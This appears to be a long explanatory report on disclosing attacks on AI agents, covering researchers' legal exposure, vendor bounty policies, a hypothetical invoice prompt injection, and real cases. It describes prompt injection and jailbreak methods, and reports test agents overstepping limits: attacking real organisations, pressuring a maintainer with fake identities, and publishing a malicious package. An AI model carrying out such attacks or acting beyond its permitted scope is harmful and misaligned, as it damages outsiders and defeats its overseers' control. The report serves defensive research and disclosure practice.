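The last step is a test that the vendor runs, alone or with the researcher. Only the vendor can use a private copy with the real defences, switch off one filter at a time, and search its records to see how many customers have the dangerous settings. But everyone else then has to take the vendor's word for the result. If the researcher supplies the invoice and both sides keep logs, others have less to take on trust.

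### Who can still prosecute, sue or ban the researcher

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to use it against good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Under the same policy, breaking an access rule in a product's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. The department still wants to pursue people who knowingly access parts of a computer they aren't allowed to use, such as someone with one email account who gets into other users' emails. Testing an attack on a stranger's mailbox would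 be close to that example.

The policy gives researchers only limited protection. Krebs on Security reported that legal experts told researchers to remain cautious because they can't use the policy as a defence in court and it doesn't shield them from civil claims. A company could sue under the same Act, or under a section of US copyright law on bypassing technical locks. State prosecutors and other countries can apply their own laws. The department has archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated, so anyone relying on it should check the current rules.

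It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The definition concerns security flaws, so a hidden sentence that makes an agent leak a file fits it fairly well, but a prompt that makes a model write something offensive may not.

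Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises, one legal and one technical. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that prevented their research. Under the technical promise, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal when it did. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't favour friendly researchers.

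Longpre and colleagues also wanted someone other than the company to make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft. But the proposal doesn't protect researchers who test the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it, and it covers only civil claims, not criminal charges.

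In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that puts much of the legal promise into practice. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known on request that the research was in good faith.

According to HackerOne's guidance, a company can't withdraw this protection retroactively. But each company has to opt in, and doing so doesn't add any products to the list that researchers may test. The statement also has no equivalent of the technical promise, so a researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose their account.

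The biggest gap for agents is that a company can make promises only about its own systems. The invented bookkeeping product might run on one company's model, read mail through a second company's service and keep files with a third. If the product's maker adopted HackerOne's wording, the other three could still sue or close accounts. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires anyone testing the risks of MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to comply with any third parties' terms of service. Running the test mailbox and file store on one's own server reduces this risk, if the product allows it.

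### The retailer's shopping assistant

When a product's owner takes no part in a live test, the results can be very hard for anyone but the testers to check. In July 2026, the company Rein Security reported a chain of flaws in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant but didn't name the retailer. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the assistant could fetch content from outside websites. The testers used this to plant instructions, and say they eventually ran their own code in the environment where the assistant operates.

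Their account of what they avoided is reassuring but limited. They ran the retailer's app on an emulator, software that imitates a phone. They said that they modified no production systems, saw no user data from outside their own session, and did not intentionally make the service unavailable. They found the flaws on 12 March and reported them the next day. They published on 16 July, 125 days after the report and well beyond the 90-day window they cited, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws.

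But an emulator isolates only the phone. The app's requests still went to the retailer's servers, and running code there is a much bigger step than getting an odd reply in a chat window. A tester can run code without changing anything, for example a command that only returns a value, so the claim of harmlessness depends on which commands the testers ran, and SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report them. It describes the project as independent and mentions no permission from the retailer. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which suggests that Rein did not feel well protected legally.

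Without the name, an outsider can't repeat the test, ask the retailer for its version or find out whether the problem was fixed. The code-execution claim especially needs independent checking, because a language model can print convincing output for a command that never ran, and some products deliberately let the agent run code in a sandbox. The finding could be anything from a misunderstanding to a serious breach. The last of the five stages, map-service keys visible in the app's traffic, doesn't seem to depend on the other four. Rein also wasn't a neutral observer, since it had set out to show that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are not enough.

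The report may well be accurate, but for now its live-system result rests only on the researchers' own account. A coordinator who had seen the logs could strengthen the evidence without naming the retailer.

### Test agents that reached real people

Rein's testers at least chose which system to attack. In two sets of tests in 2026, agents targeted outsiders whom the testers had not meant to involve. The testers had given the agents hacking challenges and switched off the usual safeguards against misuse, so these agents were far more likely to cause trouble than a bookkeeping agent reading invoices. These containment failures are still relevant to anyone who gives a test agent working tools.

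The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 trials on simulated networks in July and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

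Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to have no internet access. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no connection, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had left them connected. One model also published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic discovered the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

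Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that interpretation despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. One model did stop after identifying its target as real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started partway through the test, so testers can't rely on an agent to stop itself.

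### Isolation and stopping rules

Anthropic has since asked outside testers of its unreleased models to follow stricter practices if they work with reduced cyber safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluations should by default run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this every time. They should also confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, because an agent that can't complete a task often looks for ways around it. AISI had seen this happen when some of its prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, although in other runs agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed.

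Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. That is good advice for an agent whose job is to attack something, but in the invoice experiment, telling the bookkeeping agent not to email outsiders would change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. There, the network has to enforce the limits instead. The replica's mail server could accept messages to any address but deliver them all to the test mailbox, so the agent could complete the attack without reaching anyone.

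The researcher should also register the invented supplier's domain before putting it on an invoice, to make sure it doesn't belong to a real company. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model attacked that company.

The researcher should write the stopping rules before the first trial, and have software enforce any that must take effect faster than a person can react. In the invoice case, the test should stop if a message goes to an address outside the experiment, if anyone else's data appears, or if the agent uses a tool outside the plan. The researcher can't switch off the vendor's agent on a live product, but can cut off its access to the test mailbox and files, and should practise this beforehand.

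If other people's data appears, Longpre and colleagues say the researcher should stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. Deleting every copy conflicts with keeping full logs of the experiment. A reasonable compromise is to remove the data from the log and record what kind of data it was, when it appeared and what the agent had just done.

### When to stop short of a live test

Sometimes a researcher should not test the live product at all. The clearest case is an attack whose effects can't be undone, such as a payment to a real bank or the deletion of shared records. Another is an attack that relies on text planted on a public web page, because other people's agents may read it before the researcher's own agent does. A researcher should also hold back if the terms of service forbid the test and the vendor offers no safe harbour. A live test may be unnecessary if the vendor already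 accepts that the weakness exists, since another successful attack would add little.

Researchers who stop before testing the real product may not learn that their attack works only on a replica. The road-sign attacks, for example, mostly failed on commercial cars. If a vendor invites testing and the researcher can act as both the attacker and the only victim, two or three careful trials are very valuable, and a paper that omits them should explain why.

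The explanation should make clear that nobody tried. "We could not confirm the attack on a live system" might mean that the researcher never ran the test or that it failed ten times, and those are very different findings. If there were failed attempts, the paper should give their number and dates. For the invented invoice attack, it could say:

"Nobody has tried this attack on a live product. The terms of the products considered forbid such tests, and no vendor has given permission."

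The first sentence should also appear in the abstract, next to the 70% success rate.

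## Deciding whom to tell before the attack is confirmed

Researchers should say in their paper if nobody has tried the attack on a live product, but the same admission can stop a private report from getting a reply. Disclosure programmes mostly exist to collect faults that engineers can reproduce and fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, asks people not to report flaws in its own website that nobody can exploit. The request is reasonable, but a researcher whose attack has worked only on a replica can't yet say whether anyone could exploit the real product.

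Bug bounty programmes are also short of time. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, AI-generated reports of flaws that don't exist have overwhelmed some companies and led them to suspend their programmes. In summer 2026 Apple limited how many bugs one researcher could file, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. An honest report of an attack shown only on a replica joins the same queue as the invented flaws, and reviewers sorting it quickly will look for a working demonstration.

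### What vendors' policies cover

In their survey of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues also recorded which kinds of flaw the vendors' disclosure policies accept. They took the companies from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. To find each company's policy, they checked bounty platforms, search engines, and the standard file that websites use for security contacts. Of the vendors, 40% paid for reports and 16% accepted them without paying. Another 21 gave little more than a contact address.

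Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 |
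| Actions the attacker has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because more than nine in ten of the 264 vendors did not mention prompt injection in their policies, and the same is true of the topic in every other row.

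Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws defined by their result, such as a stranger reading private data, and least willing to accept those defined by what the model wrote. The invented invoice attack fits two rows of the table because it uses prompt injection to reach private data. A report of it is therefore more likely to fall within a programme's scope if it starts with the stolen file rather than the hidden sentence.

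Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws are a bigger obstacle. Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrable security impact, and five excluded flaws that could not be reproduced reliably. Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch it. Results from a replica are weakest on impact and reproducibility, because the researcher has shown both only on a copy. Some of the vendors that most encourage AI reports make exceptions for a strong proof of concept, but each vendor can decide whether an attack on a replica qualifies.

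Piao and colleagues grouped the vendors into 46 that explain how to report AI flaws, 115 that don't mention them, and 103 they call restrictive. "Restrictive" is a harsh label, since only seven of the 103 explicitly refused AI reports, and the researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96. Vendors that don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

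The survey ends in August 2025, and policies have changed since. At that time, OpenAI considered model security problems unsuitable for a bounty because nobody could fix them directly. Its newer Safety Bug Bounty accepts some agent hijacks. A researcher should read the current policy even if an earlier version ruled the attack out.

The company that most needs a report about an agent may be the least prepared to receive it. Among companies that develop models, 48% had a disclosure programme covering AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The maker of a bookkeeping product, for example, chooses the product's filters and approval prompts but is less likely than the model's developer to have a programme for flaws in them. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they use, so that researchers can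 report to both.

### Scope and secrecy at the large developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has found several jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for multiple developers. The table combines their account, OpenAI's announcement, and the form comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

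| Recipient | What it accepts | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers need OpenAI's approval to join; a secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injections that make an agent harm its user or leak sensitive information | The attack must work at least half the time |
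| Anthropic, weapons bounty | The same kinds of jailbreak as OpenAI's weapons bounty | Researchers need Anthropic's approval to join, and its consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a repaired one |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Jailbreaks that make Fable 5, one of its models, help with cyberattacks | Open to anyone, unpaid, no secrecy agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication and may tell other vendors |
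| Google, AI bounty | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Excludes jailbreaks; content problems go elsewhere |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws | Model problems go to a separate email address |
| CERT/CC | Flaws in any company's system | Accepts anonymous reports; its form has 13 required fields |

Attacks that hijack agents are easier to report than jailbreaks. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes three flaws in Anthropic's Claude.ai that together let an attacker plant invisible instructions and take data from a user's past conversations. Oasis reported them through Anthropic's ordinary disclosure programme, and Anthropic has fixed the injection flaw. Oasis had found the flaws in the live product, and the attack worked on a default session. A researcher who had tested an attack only on a replica could use the same programme, but would have much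 weaker evidence.

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. In its policy, Google says they affect only the user's own session, and it has also said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The first reason makes sense for rude or embarrassing answers, but not when a model explains how to make a weapon, because the likely victims are other people. It would not apply to the invoice attack either, because the attacker and the victim are different people.

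Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the second reason because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the reporting tools built into Google's products. Users could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but the tools had no place to describe the method, and Google did not promise to act on reports made through the unlawful-content form. Google would still need some way to hear about dangerous jailbreaks, even if it is right that a bounty is a poor way to repair them.

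In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI through the address set aside for model problems. The jailbreak worked on many kinds of harmful request, and he included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. This is one researcher's account of one report, and somebody may have read the message without replying. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the flaw is being fixed, and has no date after which publishing would be reasonable.

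Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some companies don't respond to reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's own records of its models' risks could later be used to prove negligence, which gives companies a motive to avoid acknowledging reports. The essay has no evidence that this motive affected any particular company, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a report went unanswered for this reason or because the safety team was overworked.

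The criticism of secrecy agreements has firmer evidence because the terms are public. A temporary agreement protects people by keeping a dangerous jailbreak private while the developer fixes it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements have no end date, and Anthropic's explicitly continues after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

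Telling other developers is especially important for a class-level flaw. The current agreements don't make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may then warn another whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who suspects that several companies are affected should settle this before signing an agreement, because the right to warn the others may matter more than the bounty.

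Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can work without such an agreement. It lets researchers publish and contact other vendors while agreeing a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 days after launch because of its hacking abilities.

### Forms that accept hazards

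Reports can go to public databases and government bodies as well as to AI developers. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms of 12 reporting systems, including all three kinds, when they developed FLARE-AI.

| Feature | Systems that have it |
|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | 3: Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database |
| A route to public disclosure | 9: all except OpenAI's form for reporting content, CISA and MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI |
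| A process for sharing reports with others | 8: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bounty form, CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE ATLAS, Mozilla's 0DIN bounty and the OECD's reporting framework |
| Hazards explicitly in scope | 5: 0DIN, the OECD framework, and three public databases (the AI Incident Database, AVID and AIAAIC) |

A hazard here is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, even if they haven't yet. None of the developers' own forms lists hazards, but they do accept vulnerabilities, which Longpre and colleagues define almost identically. The sharing row records only whether a process exists, not whether developers pass reports to competitors.

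FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting all kinds of flaw, including hazards that have harmed nobody. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. The invented invoice attack has harmed nobody but could help a criminal, so the form would treat it as a vulnerability.

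FLARE-AI requires only six fields, which don't include the steps for reproducing the flaw. The reporter can add up to 24 more details, including statistics from repeated trials. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI deliver it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases.

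This removes much of the repeated form-filling, but it can't make a vendor accept a replica result. Among the 49 experts consulted between June and August 2025, reporters preferred short forms and recipients wanted more detail. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped remove confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

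Recipients also said they urgently need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about this. On any other form, the reporter should include it in the description.

### What the UK agencies advise

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have published principles for programmes that take reports of ways round an AI system's safeguards. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, covers other techniques as well as jailbreaks. Its list, which Parsons (2026) quotes in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, includes agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection, so the invoice attack would qualify.

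The principles drew on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents, and on the NCSC's advice about software flaws. As summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a programme should have a clear scope, so participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each a unique identifier.

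Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies also want developers to have mature security management and disclosure procedures first, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports. This is sensible advice for a large developer, but a small company might take it as a reason to wait, leaving researchers with nowhere to send reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that even a young company publish a contact address, which costs almost nothing.

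The agencies left several questions open, including how companies should handle an attack that works on several models and how to judge an attack's severity without knowing where people use the model. Someone reporting a replica result faces both questions. The identifier is still useful, because a researcher can number the report and its logs and ask every recipient to quote the number.

### What a bounty payment settles

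A vendor may accept a report and pay for it without having repaired the flaw or warned its customers. Two cases from 2026 involve coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Strangers can post comments there, and the agents read them.

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the first with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and they called it "Comment and Control". Instructions planted in a comment or in the title of a proposed change could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials, the secret keys that give access to other systems. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings. The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

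| Vendor | Told | Paid | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | $100 on 25 November | Blocked one tool and revised its documentation |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 on 20 January 2026 | Added safety wording to the model's standing instructions |
| GitHub, owned by Microsoft | 8 February 2026 | $500 on 4 March | Classified it as a known architectural limitation |

The payments are good evidence that the attacks were real, but a poor guide to their severity. Anthropic paid the least, even though it rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, GitHub at first called its flaw a known issue that it "could not reproduce". It still paid less than a month after receiving the report, so a vendor's first failure to reproduce an agent attack is not conclusive.

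The repairs were also partial. Guan said that Google's agent kept the same tools after the change, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle if reworded. He had not demonstrated the second claim, because he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's repair.

The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan said that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Their security software won't flag it, because scanners look for CVE identifiers. Anthropic's revised documentation helps only customers who go back and read it. An advisory could have told customers to update and to limit what the agents were allowed to do, though this wouldn't have fixed the problem completely. Guan published his account in April 2026, about six months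 after his first report.

Someone who wants customers to hear about a flaw should explicitly ask the vendor for an advisory, and ask again before the vendor closes the report. Otherwise the vendor may consider the matter finished once it has paid the reporter.

In the second case, Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that he reported several flaws in Anthropic's agent, and that Anthropic paid bounties across the rounds of reports. Each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe actions, so he knew where to look next. By the last round, he said, he could recover secrets by a route that every earlier patch had left open.

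Meged traced the flaws to the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The harness might approve a command because it only reads a file, and a later step might then publish the result. Each decision looks safe, but together they leak a secret. He praised Anthropic's patches and its treatment of him, but argued that paying for one bypass at a time suggests a problem is closed when its cause remains. Google's advisory, by contrast, identified a fault in the design by describing its change as an update to the "trust model".

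This is Meged's own account, and his company sells automated security testing. A healthy bounty programme would produce roughly the same series of paid reports and quick patches. But Microsoft's threat researchers also found that Anthropic's GitHub agent could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content. Novee presented its work at the Black Hat security conference in August (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*).

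A bounty form covers one flaw, so a researcher can easily report a design weakness as a series of unrelated bugs. After a second bypass with the same cause, the researcher should write a separate report about the cause, list the earlier report numbers, and ask who is responsible for the design. Meged also wants vendors to discuss the problem with each other, because he found the same pattern in all three companies' agents.

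### When many vendors are affected

If several products may share a flaw, the researcher should generally tell, on the same day, everyone who can reduce the harm. For an agent, that usually means the developer of the model and the companies that make the products, since those companies can add an approval step or remove a tool. Customers normally hear later, when there is something they can do.

Telling vendors one at a time is risky because the first vendor's patch can reveal the flaw. Meged could work out his next attack on Anthropic's agent from its last patch, and an attacker could study the same patch for ways to attack a competitor's product. In "Comment and Control", GitHub learned of its flaw nearly four months after Anthropic learned of a similar one. Guan may have found the GitHub flaw later, but the gap shows how long a vendor can remain exposed to a technique another vendor already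 knows.

Telling everyone at once makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with 30. The 2% is invented, and the figure may be higher for large companies because more employees see the report.

The researcher can reduce the damage from a leak by telling every vendor what the attack achieves and which features make a product vulnerable, but sending the working text only to vendors that have agreed to test it. If the summary leaks, attackers learn that the weakness exists, which they probably already knew in the case of prompt injection.

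Public incident databases publish the reports they receive, so reporting to one may end the embargo. FLARE-AI automatically suggests recipients, which can include these databases as well as vendors. It is designed to give the databases only public information and send the technical details to developers, but the reporter should still check the list of recipients before sending the report.

Vendors can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. The agreement wouldn't by itself get a warning to a small bookkeeping company that builds on a member's model.

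One proposal is an independent clearinghouse for these reports, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long repairs took.

A clearinghouse would save researchers from negotiating with each company and prevent any single vendor from suppressing a report. But it would also hold working attacks on flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaw reports in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse that graded attacks would have to keep at least some of them. It would also depend on developers for money and cooperation, so its independence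 would need protection. For unconfirmed attacks, it might be most useful for persuading vendors to provide private test copies of their products, which a lone researcher can rarely obtain.

### Reporting the invoice attack

Suppose the researcher in the invented invoice case finds three bookkeeping products whose public documentation describes an agent much like the replica. One maker has a bug bounty that mentions prompt injection, another lists only a security email address, and the third has no channel for security reports. The researcher should write to the first two makers and the model's developer on the same day, and ask CERT/CC to help reach the third maker.

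The first message to a product's maker could read:

> I have found that text hidden in a supplier's invoice can make a bookkeeping agent email a private file to an outsider. I have confirmed this only on a replica, where it worked in 14 of 20 trials on 4 and 5 May. I have not tried it on your product, and your defences may stop it. Your product could be exposed if its agent reads hidden text in documents and can email files to new addresses without asking the user. Could an engineer check those two points? I can send the invoice, the replica's settings and the full logs to whoever will test them. Other products may be affected, and I am telling their makers too. I have not published anything and would like to agree a publication date with you.

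The researcher states the doubt once in the message, by saying what they did and did not test. An engineer could not act on added phrases such as "may potentially be vulnerable". The two questions also give the maker something to check without reproducing the attack. If the product already strips hidden text, the maker can say so in a sentence, though the researcher should ask whether anyone has tested that defense against a reworded invoice. If the product sends files to new addresses without asking, the maker has good reason to run the full test.

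The researcher should leave the working invoice out of the first message because they don't yet know who reads the inbox. Mentioning the other vendors early lets the recipient object before anyone agrees to secrecy. If the bounty's terms forbid contact with other vendors, the researcher should ask for a written exception or report outside the bounty and give up the payment.

The model's developer needs a slightly different message. It should start with the exact model version, the success rate, and the result for the same invoice without the hidden sentence (0 of 20). The researcher should also ask whether the developer will warn companies that build products on the model, because the researcher can't identify them all.

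The researcher may need a coordinator for the other makers as well. Christey and Wysopal's old draft gave a vendor seven days to acknowledge a report, which is still a fair limit for a reply from a person. If the vendor doesn't answer a reminder within another week, the researcher should pass the case to CERT/CC with copies of the messages. The same applies if the makers can't agree on a publication date or if the list of affected products grows too long for one person to manage.

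CERT/CC may decline the case, particularly if the report names no products, so the researcher should list all three products and explain which of their documented features match the replica. Like the researcher, a coordinator can't test a hosted product without permission, but it can put the researcher's two questions to the right engineer at each company and tell the researcher which companies have answered.

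## Deciding what to publish, and when

A researcher who has reported an attack privately still has to decide whether to publish it, in how much detail and how soon. For an ordinary software flaw, these decisions depend mostly on the date of the patch. But an attack on an AI agent may never be patched, and an unconfirmed one may turn out to be a false alarm.

### Sharing attacks early or holding them back

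Bargury (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argues that privately reporting individual injections does users little good. When a vendor blocks one wording, the weakness remains, and someone finds another wording that works, often the same day. Calling the flaw fixed then gives customers false confidence. Bargury sees the underlying problem as a design choice, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user. He argues that customers need vivid examples to decide how much of that power to accept, and that vendors won't hold back a powerful feature without public scrutiny.

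He would therefore treat an injection like malware. Security companies share each new virus publicly as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple. They usually share it as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that lets others recognise it without receiving a copy.

This comparison is weaker for an attack that a researcher invented. Defenders mostly collect malware from criminals, so sharing it gives criminals little they don't already have, but a researcher's unpublished injection may be new to criminals. Publishing only a hash wouldn't help defenders much, because changing one word of the hidden sentence changes the hash but hardly changes the attack. A useful warning has to describe the method or include the text.

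Bargury does accept private disclosure where a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it, and says that such reports should be about the agent's architecture. In the invented invoice case, a report would cover the agent's ability to email files to new addresses without asking the user, but not the wording of the hidden sentence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for holding back because attackers can use a powerful jailbreak posted on social media to collect dangerous information before the developer repairs the model. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. This is good evidence that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but it doesn't establish that they got them from researchers' publications.

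Researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. They combined simple techniques that were already public. Attackers can presumably do the same, so keeping one more jailbreak secret protects people less than it seems to. But the finding also means that techniques stay useful to attackers long after publication.

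Bargury disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about how much a repair achieves. Bargury says blocking a prompt does little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some defences block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. At least one large vendor, Google, is closer to Bargury on prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

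Both sides seem partly right. The tests of the PIPETTE defence showed that a repair can stop most people who copy an attack but fewer of those who can adapt one. Publication mainly helps the copiers, so even an imperfect repair is worth waiting for if the vendor can make it quickly.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the writers are discussing different flaws. Bargury writes about agents that attackers turn against their users, who can protect themselves by removing a tool or requiring approval before the agent sends a file. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are most worried about models that explain how to make weapons. The likely victims of those weapons are strangers who can't act on a warning, and nobody can take the instructions back once a model has given them. A person can therefore consistently support early publicity for the first kind of flaw and a strict embargo for the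 second.

Both arguments are also about attacks that someone has seen work. Anyone deciding whether to publish an unconfirmed attack also has to consider the harm a false alarm would do.

### When publishing helps attackers more

Researchers often assume that disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because it generally does with software bugs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questions whether this holds for AI. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

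Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the idea anyway or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply a method but not discover it, whom the paper places in a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they didn't already know of the problem, a good remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

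Software bugs do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws in locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

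Like flaws in physical locks, the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse are often hard to patch. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

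They were mainly concerned with people using AI to attack society, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to attacks on AI agents. Prompt injection falls between the lock and the software bug, because it has no complete remedy but the maker of a hosted bookkeeping product can add an approval step for every customer in one evening. The Goldilocks zone is also narrow for the invoice attack, because anyone who can write an English sentence can use it and many of them could have thought of it.

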